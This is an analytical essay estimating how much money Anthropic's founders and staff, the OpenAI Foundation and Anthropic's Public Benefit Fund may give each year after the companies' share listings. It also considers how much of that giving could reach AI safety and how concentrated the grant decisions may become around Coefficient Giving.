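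Another forecast, from 2026, put staff ownership at 24% of Anthropic and staff pledges at 65% of those holdings, or about 16% of the company, worth $230 billion at the listing price. Its author called the numbers quick guesses, and the listing documents suggest they were much too high. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that staff and other insiders, excluding the founders, could sell up to 10% of their restricted holdings when trading began. That limit was about 315 million shares, so the group probably holds around 3.15 billion shares and options, or 17% of the company. TechCrunch's estimate of staff pledges equals about 240 million shares, only 8% of that holding.

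Even allowing for staff who do not take part in the match, the typical participant has probably pledged much less than the maximum. Former employees and recent recruits also hold some of the stock, and the count may leave out shares that have already moved to DAFs. But only a very large error could explain the gap between 8% and 65%.

### Whether rich donors keep their pledges

Very rich people usually give slowly. Reich told the Asterisk audience that in earlier waves of wealth they gave about 1% to 1.5% of their fortunes a year, despite public efforts to persuade them to give more. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes a similar figure, 1.2%, from Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly. He doubts that $50 billion a year will be given, even though he would benefit from a large increase in donations.

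These rates apply to a donor's whole fortune, whereas Ransohoff's 10% applies only to the pledged part. The seven founders' shares were worth about $140 billion at the listing price. Giving 1.2% of that a year would come to $1.7 billion. A 10% payout from the pledged $112 billion would come to $11.2 billion, which is 8% of the founders' whole holding and nearly seven times as much.

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, shows how a donor can keep a promise and still give slowly. Signatories can give the promised money during their lives or in their wills, so nobody can say a living signatory has broken the promise. A fortune that earns 7% a year while its owner gives away 1.2% doubles in about 12 years, and many of the original signatories are richer now than when they signed. If the owner gave away 10% a year instead, the fortune would still take about 20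 years to halve.

A signature is also weak evidence of what a particular person will do. Elon Musk signed in 2012 and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar in 2010. Geneva Global lists Omidyar among Silicon Valley's praised donors and Musk among the unhelpful ones. The firm concludes that Silicon Valley produces good donors no more often than other places, but it bases this on a handful of hand-picked names. It has a better argument from the journalist Michael Kavate, whom it quotes. He could find only two major billionaires who had consistently given away 10% or more of their fortunes a year: MacKenzie Scott, the ex-wife of Amazon's founder, and Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops.

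Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster, because they believe AI brings both extreme danger and great promise. Reich said at the Asterisk event that someone who thinks AI will transform society within ten years has much less reason to build a foundation that lasts forever. If AI creates abundance, there may be fewer problems for charity to solve, and if it might cause a catastrophe, the money is most useful beforehand.

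This is a good reason to expect Anthropic's founders to exceed 1.2%. It is weaker support for 10%, because people often fail to act on their stated beliefs when doing so takes a lot of work. The founders run a company that is growing very fast, and they would need to choose recipients for billions of dollars a year or hire people to do so. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that putting philanthropic money to use is hard and doesn't happen automatically once someone has it.

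Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the closest precedent. They signed the Giving Pledge early and have kept giving. Pollard reports that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. Because they made that transfer before the listing, they can no longer keep the shares for themselves when the company goes public. Anthropic's founders have not announced a similar transfer.

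#### Money already in DAFs

For employees who have put shares into DAFs, the remaining uncertainty is how fast the money will be paid out. Berger understands the average DAF to pay out around 20% a year, and Ransohoff uses 20% to 25%. Reich accepts that industry reports show 15% to 20%, but objects that they do not publish figures for each account. An average of 20% could mean that half of the money is in accounts that pay out 40% a year and half is in accounts that pay out nothing.

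Reich thinks newly rich AI staff are at particular risk of leaving money idle. They are young and busy, and wealth advisers encourage them to take the tax deduction now and decide on the grants later. The organisations that hold DAFs also earn fees on the balance. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a DAF provider that works with Anthropic, told Pollard that people in AI are already giving. Nash can see what his customers do, but his company benefits when more people open accounts.

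### A separate rate for each pool

The estimates below use different payout rates for a foundation with a published plan, founders with a revocable pledge, and staff with DAFs, because a single rate would ignore most of the evidence. They use the OpenAI Foundation's reported assets and Anthropic's $83 listing price.

| Pool | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $8.4 billion |
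| Anthropic founders | $1.7 billion | $5.6 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Anthropic staff and match | $3.3 billion | $6.6 billion | $20 billion |
| Total a year | $6 billion | $15 billion | $40 billion |

In the low case, the OpenAI Foundation keeps giving what it promised for 2026, the founders give like other very rich people, and staff transfer half of a $66 billion pool and then grant 10% of it a year. In the middle case, the foundation spreads its $25 billion plan over ten years, and the founders pay out 5% and the staff 10% of everything pledged. In the high case, the foundation pays out 5%, the founders 10%, and the staff 20% of a $100 billion pool.

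Ransohoff's $37 billion is close to the top of this range. Reaching it would require donors to keep nearly all their promises and to give much faster than most rich people have. The middle figure of $15 billion is a more reasonable expectation at these share prices, once the donors are free to sell. That figure would be higher if the OpenAI Foundation eventually became a private foundation and had to meet the 5% minimum, as Berger suspects it will. The table leaves out the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund because Anthropic has given no timetable for its spending.

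### When the donors can sell

Anthropic's staff had one large opportunity to sell stock before the listing, a tender offer in February 2026. In this sale, which the company arranged between staff and investors, staff reportedly sold about $5 billion worth, with a limit of $10 million each. Their DAFs reportedly sold only about $250 million because a separate rule capped those sales. The DAFs therefore held a great deal of stock and relatively little cash for most of 2026.

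The November listing valued Anthropic at over 50% more than a private funding round had in May, when the figure was $965 billion, according to SmartAsset. The lock-up releases insiders' shares in stages, and MarketWatch took this schedule from the prospectus:

| Date | Additional shares that may be sold |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million, held by staff and other insiders apart from the founders |
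| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the company's 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| After later earnings reports | The rest, in stages over the following year |

The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including some the company has yet to issue. Only about a tenth of them will be free to sell by early February. Another 1.7 billion will be released after the 2026 results, bringing the total to about a fifth. That is the first really large batch, and its timing fits the spring 2027 date for most staff sales and gifts.

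Lock-ups delay giving by a known amount, so forecasters can easily allow for them, but the share price when they end is harder to predict. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares of Cerebras, an AI chip company, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, while some staff still held theirs. At Anthropic, each lock-up release also adds potential sellers, which could lower the price that later donors receive. If the price falls, an employee who pledged a fixed number of shares can donate all of them and still give far less money than expected.

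Donors take longer to make grants than to sell shares. According to one forecast made before the listing, Anthropic staff would start giving on Coefficient Giving's scale three to nine months after it, or between February and August 2027. The later part of that window looks more realistic because so few shares can be sold before spring. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all the shares they kept. The first full year in which all the Anthropic donors could give at their normal rate is therefore 2028, and low totals in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether they intend to keep their pledges.

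OpenAI's timetable is less certain. In September Smith reported that people expected it to list in 2026 as well. Fortune (2026) gave its last private valuation as $852 billion in June, and mentioned reports that its finances were weaker than Anthropic's and its shares less sought after in private trading. The OpenAI Foundation has already begun making grants without a listing, and could raise more cash through private sales. But a 5% payout rate would require about $8 billion a year, more than the $6.6 billion of shares that OpenAI's current and former staff sold in October 2025. A public market would make sales of that size much easier to repeat every year.

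### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety organisations have made plans based on expected donations from a new billionaire before. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund said it would give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion. Magazines estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at more than $20 billion, so the forecast looked reasonable based on public figures.

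The fund also moved quickly. It took open applications and gave dozens of outside people budgets to make their own grants. FTX's charitable arm as a whole donated about $190 million in roughly six months, which was unusually fast for a new foundation. Some people left their jobs to start organisations, expecting the field to have two very large funders from then on.

In November 2022, FTX could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. It had lent billions of dollars of their money to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

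Some organisations then worried that they might have to return money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain payments made before a collapse, known as clawback, to share among creditors. The federal rules generally reach back two years, and state laws can reach further. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Other groups had to decide whether to spend their grants or hold them in case the estate asked for them back.

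In the formula, the company's value fell to almost nothing, and a sincere pledge could not make up for that. Clawback made the result worse than zero, because recipients could also lose grants from earlier months. Meanwhile, more people were competing for roughly the same amount of money as before FTX arrived, which raised the standard for applicants.

#### How Anthropic shares differ

Anthropic's donors own shares in a business whose annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz found in the listing documents that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. FTX also had real revenue, but its apparent wealth depended on customers' deposits and on tokens it had created. Anthropic's accounts have gone through the checks required for a public listing, and thousands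 of investors now trade its stock daily.

The risk of clawback is also much smaller. If Anthropic failed, a charity that had already received cash from a founder would normally keep it, because the money was the founder's own and the company's creditors would usually have no claim to it. A court could still reverse a gift if the founder had been personally insolvent or had made it to cheat creditors. For DAFs, the bigger danger is holding Anthropic stock for too long, since the shares could lose value or become worthless.

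#### One volatile asset

Both cases depend on a single company. Anthropic's stock fell to $73.85 in its first full week of trading, below the listing price, and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). It reached $123.18 on December 3, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports. Over those two weeks, the value of the founders' pledge rose from about $100 billion to $166 billion. At a 5% payout rate, the increase would add $3.3 billion a year in giving, more than three times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026.

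Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. If demand for its models grew more slowly than it expects, those commitments could become a heavy burden even though its revenue is genuine. The same shortfall in demand would probably hurt OpenAI, whose shares make up the largest charitable pool. It would also reduce the value of the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna have set aside, so the established funder would lose money along with the new ones.

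## How much of the giving will reach AI safety

The middle forecast of $15 billion a year covers every cause the donors might choose. If 2% of it went to AI safety, the field would gain $300 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025. If 20% did, the field would gain $3 billion, about three times what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The donors' published plans and past grants are the best guide to the likely share, and they vary widely between pools.

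### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

Until recently the OpenAI Foundation was a small grantmaker. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026). In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to its tax filing, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 community groups in December 2025 through the People-First AI Fund (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026), which left roughly $500,000 for everything else, including AI safety. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the fund's first round "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in comments reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

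The foundation appears to have made earlier safety grants. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a grants database, lists awards for "superalignment", OpenAI's term for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. They include $950,000 each to the University of California, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University. Kindora dates the awards to 2025, but those two total $1.9 million, more than the $500,000 left over that year. They more likely belong to 2024, when they would have made up a quarter of the foundation's grants.

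In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year. According to Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the money would go to life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). These are the largest amounts it has announced for particular programmes in 2026:

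| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Resilience | More than $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and research on young people |
| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Open scientific datasets |
| First life sciences grants | $100 million | Research on diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| People-First AI Fund | $59.5 million | Community groups, arts organisations and local news |

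Together they account for about $415 million. The other $585 million covers other work, such as the jobs programme, and may include more resilience grants. AI resilience therefore makes up at least 13% of what the foundation has approved, assuming the foundation completed the grants it was finalising when it gave the $130 million figure.

Life sciences has received more so far. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes grants for projects such as OpenADMET, which will build datasets for predicting how the body absorbs a drug. The community grants are even less related to AI safety. In October the OpenAI Foundation chose 163 nonprofits, including a Nashville jazz workshop that plans to make its concert archive searchable and a legal aid office in Bakersfield, California. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes these grants as unrestricted, so the recipients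 don't have to use any AI.

### What counts as AI resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the resilience programme. The programme is guided by a comparison with fire and electricity, which became safe only after societies added building codes, circuit breakers and independent testing laboratories. OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation now regards alignment as one part of a larger task.

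The programme starts with four areas, and they overlap with AI safety to very different degrees:

- **AI model safety** is what most safety funders mean by the term. It covers independent testing of models, public systems for checking that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research.
- **Cyber-resilience** mostly helps organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. It overlaps with AI safety where it prepares for the new security problems that more advanced AI could create.
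- **Bio-resilience** pays for defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. AI could make engineered pandemics more likely, so many safety donors care about this work, but Coefficient funds it from a separate biosecurity programme.
- **Young people** covers research on how AI affects children's relationships, learning and development. Few AI safety funders would count it.

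Zaremba's essay did not name the recipients or break down the $130 million by area. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, less than the single grant of $36.6 million that Coefficient made to Redwood Research in November 2025. The split may well be uneven, and the foundation has a reason to favour model safety. The OpenAI Foundation announced on its website that Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, had joined its board in September 2026.

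The choice of definition also changes Coefficient's estimated dominance. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected $250 million from the foundation in 2026, a figure that covers the whole resilience programme. If only a quarter of that is AI safety money, Coefficient's share of the field's 2026 funding rises from about 56% to 63%.

### OpenAI's own spending

OpenAI the company has made a separate $1 billion commitment that is easy to confuse with the foundation's. On September 3 it promised water utilities, electric grid operators, community banks and similar bodies subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical help, under a scheme called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Because this is a discount on the company's own products, a safety research group could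 not use it to pay salaries.

OpenAI does make some cash grants for safety. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI said at the time that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas developed outside the large laboratories. Safety organisations hope for grants of this kind, but the $7.5 million equals less than 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

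### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic gave a reason to expect little AI safety money from its own fund when it announced the fund. It said that it does its safety research and its interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer) inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It keeps its biomedical research and its discounts for nonprofits in the company for the same reason. The fund is for things that Anthropic cannot easily do as a business.

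Some AI safety work would fit that description, since Anthropic earns nothing from an independent group that tests its models or a think tank that studies AI policy. But the only example Anthropic gave was harm to workers. The company has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's economic effects, and it suggested that the pace of AI progress might call for bolder measures. The first research priority in Anthropic's *Economic Research* is how AI affects workers within firms.

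Addressing labour-market harm could easily use up the whole fund. A 5% payout would be about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $20 for each American worker. Even a scheme limited to people who had lost their jobs to AI could need far more than that, so safety groups would be competing for money with a cause that could use almost any amount.

Anthropic's other giving has a similar emphasis. It has committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, according to TNW. The fellowship scheme, Claude Corps, also gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The company's gifts to Public First Action are closer to AI safety, but Anthropic has ruled out political spending from the fund. Three days after the announcement, the company still had not disclosed who the fund would support,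 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

### What Anthropic's founders and staff may fund

There is much stronger reason to expect the people who own Anthropic shares to give to AI safety. Many of them joined the company because they thought advanced AI was dangerous, and some have long-standing ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. Its main causes include AI safety, global health and animal welfare.

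Transformer documented several of these ties in March 2026. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Anthropic employee Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

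Those ties are weaker evidence than they may seem. Thirty people are a very small part of Anthropic's staff, and three of them were recruiters, who may have gone there to hire. The Amodeis have publicly distanced themselves from the movement. Donors can also be committed to effective giving without choosing AI safety, since someone who follows GiveWell's advice will mostly fund malaria prevention and childhood vaccination.

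Karnofsky offered more direct evidence in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and that they could become "a major source of donations" for nonprofits able to review the company's safety claims. He knows both the staff and the nonprofits well, but he was describing a possibility, and he helped design the policy that would create demand for those reviewers.

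#### Political gifts

Employees have already given to politicians who favour AI safety laws. By March 2026, Anthropic staff had donated $401,250 to campaigns supporting four of them, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, according to Transformer's count. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose his congressional primary, but the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*).

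The sums are tiny compared with the charitable pools, partly because federal law limits what one person may give a candidate. But the donors got no company match or tax deduction, so the donations suggest that at least some staff at both companies care enough about AI safety to spend their own money on it.

Political causes will also compete with safety nonprofits for part of this wealth. DAFs cannot fund campaigns, so employees will have to make political gifts from shares or cash they have kept. The founders have more freedom because they have not yet put their pledged shares into any charitable account.

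#### Health and other causes

Global health is AI safety's strongest rival for donors who lean towards effective altruism, largely because it is easy to fund. GiveWell has already vetted its recommended charities, and they can use hundreds of millions of dollars to buy more of the same bed nets, medicines and vaccines. A donor who wants to spend as much on AI safety must choose among many small organisations or pay somebody else to choose. Busy donors with billions to give may therefore give a lot to health charities even if they consider AI the larger problem.

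Biomedical research will appeal to other donors. Dario Amodei trained as a biophysicist, and Anthropic does biomedical research. Animal welfare has committed supporters in the movement and its own fund at Coefficient, but its charities are much smaller than those in global health, so it will probably receive less of the money. The US Treasury Secretary has predicted that one founder will give to Trump Accounts, which have no connection to any of these causes.

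### How the established safety donor divides its money

Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient's main donors, show how people with similar beliefs give once they have had years to decide. They have done more for AI safety than anyone else, yet the field received only about a third of what Coefficient directed in 2025.

In 2026 Coefficient warned that AI safety urgently needed more money and sharply increased its AI grants, but its allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities still made up about half of its expected giving. A donor can therefore be concerned about AI and still give just as much to global health.

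That one-off allocation is not a reliable guide to later years. If AI grants reach the $1 billion the funder expected, the $2 billion total for 2026 leaves almost nothing for its other causes, which suggests that some of these figures are heavily rounded or that the funder counts multi-year commitments differently. A reasonable estimate is that a donor strongly committed to AI safety gives it a third to a half of their donations. Most Anthropic staff are probably less committed, though a few will give nearly everything to AI safety.

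### The share each pool would need

The break-even share is the fraction of a pool's yearly giving that would have to go to AI safety to equal Coefficient's AI safety grants:

*s* = *B* ÷ (*r* × *V*)

Here *B* is Coefficient's yearly AI safety grants, *r* is the payout rate and *V* is the value of the pool. For example, the founders' $112 billion pledge would produce $5.6 billion a year at a 5% payout rate. About 18% of that (1 ÷ 5.6) would have to go to AI safety to match $1 billion a year in Coefficient grants.

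The table uses two values for Coefficient's grants: the $351 million it committed in 2025, its last complete year, and the $1 billion it was on track to reach in 2026. The Anthropic pools are valued at the $83 listing price.

| Pool | To match $1 billion, 5% payout | To match $1 billion, 10% payout | To match $351 million, 5% payout | To match $351 million, 10% payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, $167 billion | 12% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
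| Anthropic founders, $112 billion | 18% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic staff and match, $66 billion | 30% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| Anthropic staff and match, $100 billion | 20% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, $70 billion | 28% | 14% | 10% | 5% |

These are low hurdles for a donor who considers AI safety a priority. They fall as Anthropic's share price rises. At the $123 it reached on December 3, the founders would need only 12% at a 5% payout rate. But the hurdles rise with Coefficient's spending, which has grown about threefold in a year. If that spending reached $2 billion, every percentage in the first two columns would double.

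#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has the lowest break-even share because it is the largest pool, but its payout rate is still only about 0.6%. At that rate, all of its giving would have to go to AI safety to match Coefficient in 2026. Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. If so, it has no legal duty to pay out faster.

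If the foundation kept giving 13% of its grants to AI resilience, it would need to spend about $7.7 billion a year in total, a payout rate of 4.6%, for the resilience programme to equal Coefficient's $1 billion. If model safety received only a quarter of the resilience money, the foundation would need to spend $31 billion a year for its model safety grants alone to reach $1 billion. That is more than 18% of its assets, or about 30 times its current payout rate.

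The $25 billion plan is a more plausible route, since its only two causes are AI resilience and life sciences. If the money were split evenly between them over ten years, resilience would get $1.25 billion a year, more than Coefficient's 2026 grants. If a quarter of that went to model safety, it would come to about $310 million a year, slightly less than Coefficient committed in 2025. Based on its stated priorities, the foundation could become one of the two largest AI safety funders, but it will probably match Coefficient only if it spends much faster or if the comparison includes biosecurity and cybersecurity.

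#### The founders

The founders are the most likely to surpass Coefficient. If they paid out 5% a year and divided the money as Moskovitz and Tuna do, $1.9 billion to $2.8 billion a year would go to AI safety. Even half of the lower amount would be about $930 million, close to Coefficient's expected total for 2026.

One of the seven founders alone could change the field, even if the other six preferred medicine or poverty relief. Each founder's pledge is worth about $16 billion at the listing price. A founder who gave only to AI safety, at a 5% payout rate, would provide $800 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient committed in 2025.

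Slow giving is the main risk to this estimate. If the founders gave away 1.2% of their holdings a year, as other very rich people do, they would give only $1.7 billion a year across all causes. Nearly 60% of that would have to go to AI safety to reach $1 billion. Good Ventures has given a smaller share than that to AI safety, and the founders' known interests in health and the economy make such a large share unlikely.

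#### The staff

Anthropic's staff could also pass Coefficient, though probably later than the founders could by giving at 5%. With a $66 billion pool and a 10% annual payout rate, 15% of the staff's grants would match $1 billion. That share seems realistic because most of the money belongs to people who joined by 2024, when Anthropic was smaller and more of its recruits came from the AI safety community. At a 20% payout rate, the usual average for DAFs, under 8% would be enough.

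Cash for grants will remain limited until staff can sell more shares in 2027. Employees who care about AI safety also won't necessarily fund it through nonprofits. Someone who works on safety all day may feel that the job covers that cause and donate to malaria prevention instead.

#### The Public Benefit Fund

The Public Benefit Fund will probably not match Coefficient's giving to AI safety. To do so, it would have to give 28% of a 5% payout to AI safety, yet Anthropic has said that its own safety research will stay in the company and has mentioned no grants for safety research elsewhere. The fund's four managers could change that once the board hands over control, because they will decide what counts as a public benefit. Three of the four are founders, so if the founders are strongly interested in independent safety work, they could shift the fund's spending as well as their own.

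## Whether many donors will mean many independent decisions

If Anthropic's founders and staff keep their promises to donate, AI safety could gain thousands of new donors. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, including 600 early employees with more than $100 million. But having many donors doesn't guarantee many independent decisions. Hundreds may follow the same adviser, who would then choose all their grants. Even donors who choose for themselves may hold the same stock, so their budgets would all shrink if its price fell.

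### Why new donors delegate

Newly rich donors often lack knowledge as well as time. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer about an "ignorance gap", in which someone who has worked hard in one part of the technology industry has had little chance to learn about other people's problems.

Donors with smaller fortunes have more reason to delegate. An early Anthropic employee whose gift and match come to $20 million can grant $2 million a year at a 10% payout rate. Hiring a full-time researcher at, say, $200,000 a year would use a tenth of that. An adviser with fifty such clients could split the same salary among them, which would take 0.2% of each client's annual giving. A founder's pledge could produce some $800 million a year, enough to pay for a full grantmaking team. Founders who want separate foundations are therefore more likely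 than their employees to build them.

Donors can delegate grant decisions to different degrees. Some advisers send a list of suggested grants for the donor to approve one by one. In a pooled fund, the donor chooses only the fund, and its staff choose the recipients. A donor can also give a budget to a regrantor, usually an expert in the field, who finds projects and funds them. In principle the donor keeps the most control with a list of suggestions, but a donor who has no time to check the list will probably approve all of it.

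### The advisers

Coefficient Giving is the largest adviser to donors interested in AI safety. Its website invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, so the employee with $2 million a year would qualify. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million for global health and wellbeing from donors other than Good Ventures over the last few years.

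Some of its partners could have chosen grants without its help. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) describes a $100 million fund to reduce lead poisoning, backed by the Gates Foundation, and a $120 million fund for scientific and economic progress, launched with Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison. The Gates Foundation has a large staff, so donors evidently join these funds for reasons besides lack of time.

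Donors may be less willing to delegate AI safety grants. The $300 million was for health and related causes, where an AI engineer has no special knowledge. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about Anthropic staff using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it so well. An interpretability researcher may be able to judge a proposal for an alignment laboratory better than most professional grantmakers, but may know little about whether the laboratory is well managed or whether a policy group has any influence in Washington.

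Donors who want advice can also go elsewhere. Transformer says Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services to people who want to give large sums to AI safety. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to promise part of what they earn from selling their companies, then advises them on giving. It had collected $12.8 billion in pledges by early 2026, but its members support many causes, so only a fraction is likely to reach AI safety.

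Several competing advisers would protect the field better than one, provided they disagree often enough. Longview, the second-largest source of AI safety grants, has relied on funding from the largest, Coefficient, which granted it $16 million. The grant doesn't prove that Longview defers to Coefficient, and Longview makes its own recommendations.

### How large Coefficient's role may become

Smith wrote in September 2026 that people expect Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy, though he did not say who expects this. He called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives. Pollard quoted Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, as saying in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, but that there was plenty of room for other organisations and he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

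Both statements can be true, because Coefficient could be one of the two largest organisations and still direct a minority of the money. Berger also has a reason to sound modest, since potential donors and grantees may dislike having a single gatekeeper. When Smith asked how big Coefficient would become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. That answer is more informative, because if the founders had already agreed to give through Coefficient, its chief executive would probably have had some idea.

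Both men were also talking about philanthropy as a whole, and Coefficient could direct a fairly small share of that while still dominating AI safety. Suppose donors give $15 billion a year, including $3 billion to AI safety. If Coefficient directed $2 billion, all to AI safety, it would control 13% of the total but two-thirds of the AI safety money. Berger's prediction would be correct even though safety organisations still depended mainly on one grantmaker.

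### Personal ties

Donors who don't share an adviser may still reach the same conclusions because they know the same people. Holden Karnofsky, the Coefficient co-founder who now works at Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, a future manager of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. His colleague Amanda Askell was formerly married to Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and of Giving What We Can.

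Coefficient also has links with OpenAI. Coacci reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's giving in 2017 included $30 million for OpenAI's nonprofit. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease. Berger told Smith that the two organisations fund many of the same areas and compare notes. Trefethen's move matters more for medical research than for AI safety, but comparing notes could affect both.

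Transformer warns of groupthink because many organisations that monitor AI companies employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's staff become major donors, that worldview will gain still more influence. But funders can also agree because the evidence is good, and the field loses nothing if three of them independently conclude that a research group is excellent and all support it. The danger is greatest when funders copy one another's rejections, because several refusals then rest on one person's judgement.

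### Counting the independent decisions

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Here *s* is each funder's share of the money, as a fraction. The effective number of funders is 1 ÷ *H*, which equals the actual number when all funders have equal shares and is lower otherwise.

If four funders have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and the effective number is about 1.9. If five funders have equal shares, the index is 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If three of those five follow the same adviser, the decision-makers' shares become 60%, 20% and 20%. The index rises to 0.44 and the effective number falls to about 2.3, even though all five donors still give as much as before.

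The estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* give an effective number of about 1.9 for 2025 and about 2.7 for 2026 if Longview is fully independent. If Longview instead made the same choices as Coefficient, the 2026 number would be 1.7, lower than in 2025. That assumption is too extreme, but the measured increase in 2026 depends heavily on Longview's independence.

New wealth from Anthropic could raise the number much further or reduce it. At the payout rates discussed earlier, Good Ventures could give AI safety $1 billion a year through Coefficient, Anthropic's founders $930 million in equal parts, Anthropic's staff $1 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation $310 million for model safety, for a total of $3.24 billion. These amounts are not forecasts.

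| Who chooses the grants | Share Coefficient directs | Effective number of decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff all choose for themselves | 31% | 8.6 |
| Founders choose for themselves, staff follow Coefficient | 62% | 2.5 |
| Founders and staff all follow Coefficient | 90% | 1.2 |

Good Ventures supplies 31% of the money in every row, so it would no longer be the majority funder. But in the last row, Coefficient directs a larger share of the field's money than it did in 2025. The middle row may be the most realistic, since the founders can afford their own teams and most employees cannot. Coefficient still makes most of the decisions in that row. The result would be better if employees divided their money among several advisers.

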